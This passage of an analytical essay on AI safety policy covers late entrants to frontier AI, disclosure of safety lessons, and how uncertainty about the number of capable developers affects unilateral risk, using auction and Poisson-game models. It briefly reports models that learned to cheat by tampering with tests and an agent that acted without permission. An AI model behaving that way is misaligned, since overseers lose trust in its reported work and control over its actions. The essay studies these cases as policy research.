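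Nationality doesn't explain the results very well. The three lowest overall scores went to companies from the United States, China and Europe. Four companies, three Chinese and one French (Mistral), had not published a safety framework, which is a plan for identifying and managing severe risks. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, so a company that is behind can improve quickly. No company did well on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more powerful systems, so a late entrant has less to learn from the leaders in that area.

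Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. They also averaged about 95 models each, so many were presumably minor versions that nobody would test separately. But even if a developer tests a model well, competitors get no warning unless it publishes the results.

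A newer index tests only companies' models, not their practices. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer similar harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, and tests open-weight models without any separate safety filters, since a malicious user could leave those out. The index is useful to someone choosing a model, but it could mislead as a measure of what a developer understands, because a model can learn to refuse by imitating a more carefully trained one.

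### The advantage of coming later

Late entrants have a big advantage in being able to learn from other developers' mistakes. OpenAI did not discover that it had trained models to cheat until after they were involved in a hack. A company that read OpenAI's report could check its own training for the same fault before a similar incident happened. Late entrants can also start with monitoring tools and safety tests that didn't exist when the leaders reached the same level of capability.

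Suppose a leading lab ran into ten serious problems when it first reached some level of capability, and each had an independent 1% chance of causing an accident before the lab fixed it. The lab faced a 9.6% chance of at least one accident. It later published six of the problems. A late entrant that fixes those six in advance faces only the other four, which give it a 3.9% chance of at least one accident. The entrant is safer than the leader was at that stage, but less safe than the leader is now, because the leader has fixed all ten.

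If the late entrant catches up so fast that the leader has published only three of the ten, the late entrant's chance of an accident is 6.8%. If it doesn't read the reports, the figure is 9.6% again. It could be higher still if the late entrant trains its models differently and creates problems the leader never had.

The advantage therefore depends on how much the leaders publish, how soon, and whether the newcomer has people who can use what they publish. Z.ai and Alibaba have made a start. The index's reviewers credited Z.ai with some safety research of its own, and Alibaba with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

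### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

The leading labs depend on publication too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publication is the main way competitors learn about each other's safety work, because sharing details privately is very hard, both socially and legally. Companies that tried a private programme found it very difficult. Researchers at AI companies often tell Cotra that they read other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how those companies handle problems like monitoring. But these documents rarely contain enough detail for others to copy a method and test whether it works.

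Cotra thinks much of the current discussion about verifying companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks companies and outside investigators should first produce far more concrete evidence about how people might lose control of AI, and publish as much of it as they can. Publishing it would help companies learn from each other. It would also let outside scientists help set safety standards and judge whether an evaluator had done a good job or had been too friendly to the company.

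Cotra's earlier essay *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) discusses a much more radical idea from the AI Futures Project. Under its proposed agreement between the United States and China, everyone could see roughly anything that any one AI researcher could see, and could run any experiment that researcher could run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. If one side disliked something the other was doing, the two sides would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

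Cotra's interest comes partly from working on METR's study of four AI companies in early 2026. METR had to decide in advance what it wanted to argue, and ask only questions with an obvious connection to misalignment. It could ask about dangers it already suspected, but it couldn't make open-ended requests like "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed dangers it hadn't thought of. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When more people saw the evidence, they raised many new points.

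With total transparency, researchers at competing companies could also spot a dangerous practice and object to it immediately. Cotra thinks they may have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to do so. But she accepts that companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks the most likely outcome is a more limited system based on outside auditors.

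### When a warning also helps a rival

Even a much smaller disclosure can speed up a competitor. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting much of METR's evidence about its research speed. A full account of how a model learned to cheat might also describe a valuable training method. Labs that hide their models' reasoning make distillation harder, but outsiders are then less able to notice when a model is reasoning about something dangerous.

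In the decision rule for racing, a rival adds a risk of q × R, where q is the chance that the rival builds its system and R is the danger of that system. A lab that publishes a safety lesson might lower R but raise q. Suppose the rival is 40% likely to build a system with a 20% risk, so it adds 8%. A detailed report would cut the system's risk to 12%. If the report also raises the chance that the rival builds the system to 60%, the added risk falls to 7.2% and the lab should publish. If it raises that chance to 80%, the added risk rises to 9.6% and the lab should keep the report private.

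Secrecy is harder to defend when the rival will probably succeed anyway. If the rival in this example were already 90% likely to build its system, it would add a risk of 18%. Publishing would cut this to 12% even if it made the rival certain to succeed. For a competitor four months behind, the more serious objection to publishing is that the competitor might finish sooner and leave governments less time to prepare. A lab also has a commercial reason to exaggerate how much a disclosure would help its rivals, so it shouldn't be the only judge of that.

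Labs can often warn others about a risk without revealing how to build more capable models. For example, a lab could report that it rewarded a model for passing tests it could tamper with, and that the model learned to cheat. Competitors would learn what to look for without learning how to train a better model. Estimates of how fast a lab's methods are improving are harder to share in this way, because a competitor could use them to decide which research to pursue.

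### Which knowledge lags

Late entrants should lag least in knowing what their own models can do, since they can test a model as soon as they have one. They still have to choose to test, and few Chinese developers have published evidence that they do. General safety methods also spread fairly well, but a competitor may need months to work out the details that a system card leaves out.

Records of failures probably lag furthest behind capabilities. Distillation and open weights don't transfer them, and a lab that publishes them may embarrass itself and help a rival. Tacit judgment can arrive sooner, but only if experienced people change jobs and their new employers listen to them. Knowledge of how to control far more powerful systems can't lag much, because the leading developers have so little of it.

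A developer whose model is as capable as a leading lab's was four months ago shouldn't assume that it knows what the lab knew then about the risks. It could check by comparing the serious problems it has found in its own training with those that leading labs have published. If those labs describe failures it has never looked for, it should look for them before concluding that its model is safe.

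## When nobody knows how many actors are capable

Even after checking its model against every published failure, a developer has to allow for other developers that could take the same risky step. It may not know how many there are, and its count may leave out the one that takes the step. Bostrom and colleagues recount that until the late 1970s, only four governments were believed to know the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then staff at a magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

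### Counting wrongly

With noise of 1 and a prior for V with mean 0 and variance 1, two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54. With eight actors, the threshold should be about 1.39. If eight actors each believe there are only two, they will all use 0.54. When V = −1, each then has a 6% chance of wrongly acting, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of them does.

| Actual number | Number they assume | Somebody acts when V = −1 | Nobody acts when V = +1 |
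|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 8 | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 8 | 2% | 42% |

Overcounting is about as bad as undercounting if harms and benefits are equally large. Two actors who act as if there were eight pass up a good initiative 42% of the time. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than a missed benefit should still prefer to overcount.

Suppose the actors know that the number is equally likely to be two or eight, but not which it is. The best threshold they can share is 1.04. If V is equally likely to be −1 or +1, they make the wrong decision about 12% of the time, compared with 8% if they knew the number and adjusted the threshold to it. Learning the number would prevent nearly a third of their mistakes.

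### Uncertainty by itself

Now suppose that actors simply follow their own estimates, as in the basic model. If there are exactly five, at least one wrongly acts 58% of the time when V = −1. If the number is random but still averages five, the risk is slightly lower. With a Poisson distribution, which describes how many of a large number of independent, unlikely events happen, the chance is

1 − e^(−5 × 0.159) = 55%.

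The risk falls because an additional actor makes a difference only when all the others have held back. The first actor adds 16 percentage points of risk, the fifth adds 8, and the tenth only about 3. Three fewer actors than expected therefore lower the risk by more than three extra actors raise it. Someone makes the mistake 29% of the time with two actors and 75% of the time with eight, so an equal chance of two or eight gives an average of 52%.

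Contests show a similar effect. Kahana and Klunover, in *A note on Poisson contests*, find that contestants make less total effort when their number follows a Poisson distribution than when it is fixed at that distribution's mean. This holds if the expected number of contestants is at least two and the returns to effort don't increase.

Not knowing the number of capable actors can still do harm. Actors that set a threshold need the number, though those that follow their own estimates ignore it anyway. The comparison also holds the average at five, whereas ignorance about AI developers mostly leads to undercounting, because a company or state can hide a project much more easily than it can fake a frontier model. If five developers are public and the number of hidden ones follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, the chance of a mistake is 69%. Counting only the public developers would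 give 58%.

### What an actor's own capability reveals

Suppose twenty similar companies try to build a dangerous system, and two successes and eight successes are equally likely. Each company has a 10% chance of success in the first case and a 40% chance in the second. A company that succeeds should therefore consider eight successes four times as likely as two. Its estimate of the number of capable actors, itself included, rises from 5 to 6.8.

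Milchtaich, in *Random-Player Games*, gives the general rule. The probability that a player should assign to having n − 1 companions is proportional to n times the original probability of n players. In an extreme example, there is either a single player or a million identical ones, with equal probability. Anyone who finds themselves playing should think the odds are a million to one that they have company. Under the rule, the expected total rises from the original mean to

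mean + variance / mean,

so the less certain an actor was about the number, the more it learns from its own success.

Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, developed a general theory of games in which nobody knows how many players there are. When the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, a player's beliefs about the number of other players are the same as an outsider's beliefs about the total. This property is called environmental equivalence. If an outsider expects five capable actors, each capable actor should expect five others. Milchtaich shows that no other distribution has this property.

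The rule assumes that the actors are interchangeable. A leading lab that was sure to succeed, however many rivals were capable, learns nothing about them from its success. But a late entrant that succeeded with rented chips and published methods learns a lot, because many others could have done the same. Late entrants therefore have a particular reason to be cautious, apart from any doubts about their evidence.

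Decisive-case reasoning has the opposite effect, because if everyone else has held back, there were probably fewer of them to begin with. For an actor whose estimate is exactly at the shared threshold of 1.04, finding itself capable raises the probability of eight actors from 50% to 80%. In the decisive case, that probability falls to about 53%, so the two inferences nearly cancel.

### Auctions with an unknown number of bidders

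Oil companies have faced this problem for decades. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* reports that three petroleum engineers claimed in 1971 that the industry had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases because winning bidders ignored what winning implied about their estimates. To correct for that, a bidder needs some idea of how many rivals it has. Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin mention in *Information Aggregation in Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders* (2005) that a major oil company approached one of them in the mid-1980s about a model to predict the number of bidders, which was small but still an important uncertainty.

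Some of the earliest results are about private values, where each bidder knows what the item is worth to itself. According to *Not Knowing the Competition*, McAfee and McMillan, and separately Matthews, showed in 1987 that uncertainty about the number of bidders changes the seller's average revenue if bidders are risk-averse, but not if they are risk-neutral. Matthews (1987), in *Comparing Auctions for Risk Averse Buyers*, also studied auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and found that buyers with independent values want the number revealed if their risk aversion falls as they grow richer, and don't care if it stays constant. In these auctions, if one buyer's high value makes high values more likely for the others, even risk-neutral buyers want the number revealed, and the seller earns more by hiding it.

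Bidders seem to respond to rivals who may not exist. *Not Knowing the Competition* examines sealed-bid auctions in which firms that turned out to be the only bidder had offered several times the published minimum, even though the minimum would have won. In an experiment reported in *Resolving Uncertainty about the Number of Bidders in Independent Private-Value Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989), hiding the number of bidders raised revenue, as the theory predicts. Fewer than half of the bids met the theory's strict requirements, though many missed only narrowly.

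These results carry over poorly to frontier AI. With independent private values, the number of rivals affects only how hard a bidder must compete. But when the item is worth the same to everyone, as V is in the model of the curse, the number of rivals also affects what a bidder should infer from winning.

Harstad, Kagel and Levin studied such common-value auctions in 1990, and Harstad and colleagues later extended the theory to sales of many identical items. If there is a stable bidding rule under which higher estimates always lead to higher bids, each bid is a weighted average of the bids that would be right for each possible number of bidders. Each weight depends on how likely that number is, given that the bidder is present and on the border between winning and losing.

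In one of their examples, there are either four or eight bidders for every item, with equal probability. Bidders would bid 1/4 below their own estimates if they knew it was four, and 3/8 below if they knew it was eight. Bidders who don't know should bid 1/3 below. This is closer to 3/8 because the case with twice as many bidders gets twice the weight, as in Milchtaich's rule. The price is then 1/12 below the true value if there are few bidders and 1/24 above it if there are many, however large the auction becomes. If developers share a threshold without knowing how many of them there are, it will likewise be too strict if they are few and too loose if they are many.

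A bidder can also win because nobody else turned up. *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2023) analyses auctions with a Poisson number of bidders. In one example, the item is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. By the paper's formula, a bidder with an uninformative signal who expects nine rivals, makes a middling bid and wins should think it only 25% likely that the item is worth 1. Winning with the lowest possible bid would not be bad news, because it would mean that there were no rivals. Likewise, if no other developer could have taken a step, their inaction is no warning to a developer considering it.

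Sometimes a developer can't even put probabilities on the number of capable actors. *Auctions with uncertain numbers of bidders* (2004) models bidders who respond by planning for the worst case. A developer that did the same, and feared accidents most, would assume it had many rivals. That assumption would serve it badly if it had only one, as the 42% in the first table shows.

### What one more actor adds

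The number of capable actors is a poor guide to the danger when some are much less reliable than others. Suppose five actors each follow their own estimate, which has noise of 1, and a sixth actor joins them.

| Noise of the sixth actor | Somebody acts when V = −1 |
|---|---|
| No sixth actor | 58% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 71% |

Overlooking a developer would change the estimate of the risk a lot if its judgment is noisy, but hardly at all if it is careful. Six actors with noise of 0.5 would make the mistake 13% of the time, less often than a single actor with noise of 1. Six with noise of 2 would make it 89% of the time.

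The actors that are hardest to count may also be among those with the noisiest judgment. A secret programme can show its evidence to few outside critics, and an obscure late entrant may never have heard about the leaders' failures. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the risk from hidden actors as if they were as reliable as the known ones.

### Who can be counted today

A "handful" of companies and research labs build the most powerful AI systems, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which has data up to November 2026. A more exact count needs a definition of "capable". Laws often use the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

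The number of developers counted as capable depends on the threshold for training compute. A list by Epoch AI that stops around mid-2025 has 33 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from twelve developers. Only two of those developers, xAI and Anthropic, had a model with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, though several models on the list have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were also above 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is also an imperfect measure of ability. The 33 models include one from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, but none from DeepSeek.

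Researchers expected the counts to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028. But the same paper found little growth in the number of models close to the largest one. Each year, about 7 models come within a factor of three of the largest model's computation, and about 15 within a factor of ten. Since one developer often trains several models, the number of actors is smaller.

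The relevant number of actors depends on the initiative. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the number of capable actors grows every year. If the risky step is building a system more powerful than any that exists, the number may be fairly stable.

A capable actor must also be able to go ahead without anyone's consent, and some leading labs may not fully meet that condition. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rented their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. One supplier's refusal probably wouldn't stop a lab that could rent elsewhere, but suppliers refusing together might.

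None of these counts include secret programmes. Epoch AI's projections cover only models that become public, often some time after training. It thinks the largest models usually become public, but that assumption is weaker now that labs keep some of their strongest systems to themselves. Outsiders know about Anthropic's Model 2 because Anthropic chose to disclose it, but a government with a similar system might not disclose it.

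With open weights, the number of capable actors depends heavily on what they are trying to do. Gryc (2026) wrote in July, in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, that two new Chinese models were allegedly close to Claude Fable 5 and would have their weights released within weeks. Few organisations could train such a model, but once its weights are public, anyone with enough hardware could try to remove its safeguards. Withdrawing the model later would not reverse this increase in the number of capable actors.

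Costs could raise or lower the number of capable developers. Training a model with 10²³ FLOP, far below any of the legal thresholds, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes one future in which the cost of capable models falls sharply and more companies catch up with the frontier. In another, each generation of models needs more computing power, data and money than the last, so only the biggest companies can keep building them.

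The number of capable actors also affects what a slowdown could achieve. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them while many others are trying to catch up. But if the others were free to continue, they could eventually take the step the largest companies had agreed not to take.

Better counts of capable actors will help only the developers that use them. In Baldava's approximation of the box game, people in groups of forty set almost the same bar as people in groups of three.

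### Whether deference makes the number irrelevant

If every other actor leaves the decision to the best-informed one, the number of actors stops mattering. With noise of 0.5, the best-informed actor wrongly goes ahead 2.3% of the time when V = −1, whether there is one other capable actor or two hundred.

A poorly informed actor may not need to know how many actors are capable either. In the earlier example, A refused because of the evidence, which was enough reason for B to hold back, and refusals by other actors could only strengthen that reason.

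The number of actors matters again if they don't reliably defer. Suppose the others' estimates have noise of 2, and each actor has a 10% chance of ignoring the rule and following its own estimate. When V = −1, the chance that somebody wrongly acts is 5% with one other actor, 16% with five and 48% with twenty.

Even the best-informed actor has to consider how many others are capable of acting. If everyone else defers, it should act on any estimate above zero, given the usual prior. If the others all follow their own estimates, its decision matters only when all of them have declined, so its best threshold rises to about 0.4 with four others and about 2 with twenty.

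Deference also requires the actors to agree on who is best informed. If three labs, each with noise of 0.5, all believe they are the best informed and everyone else defers to them, the chance of a mistake is 7%, much lower than if every capable actor decided for itself. The risk then depends on how many actors would follow their own judgment, which may be easier to find out than how many are capable. Developers could state publicly whose refusal would stop them from taking a particular step. A secret programme would make no such statement, so others should assume that it would not defer.
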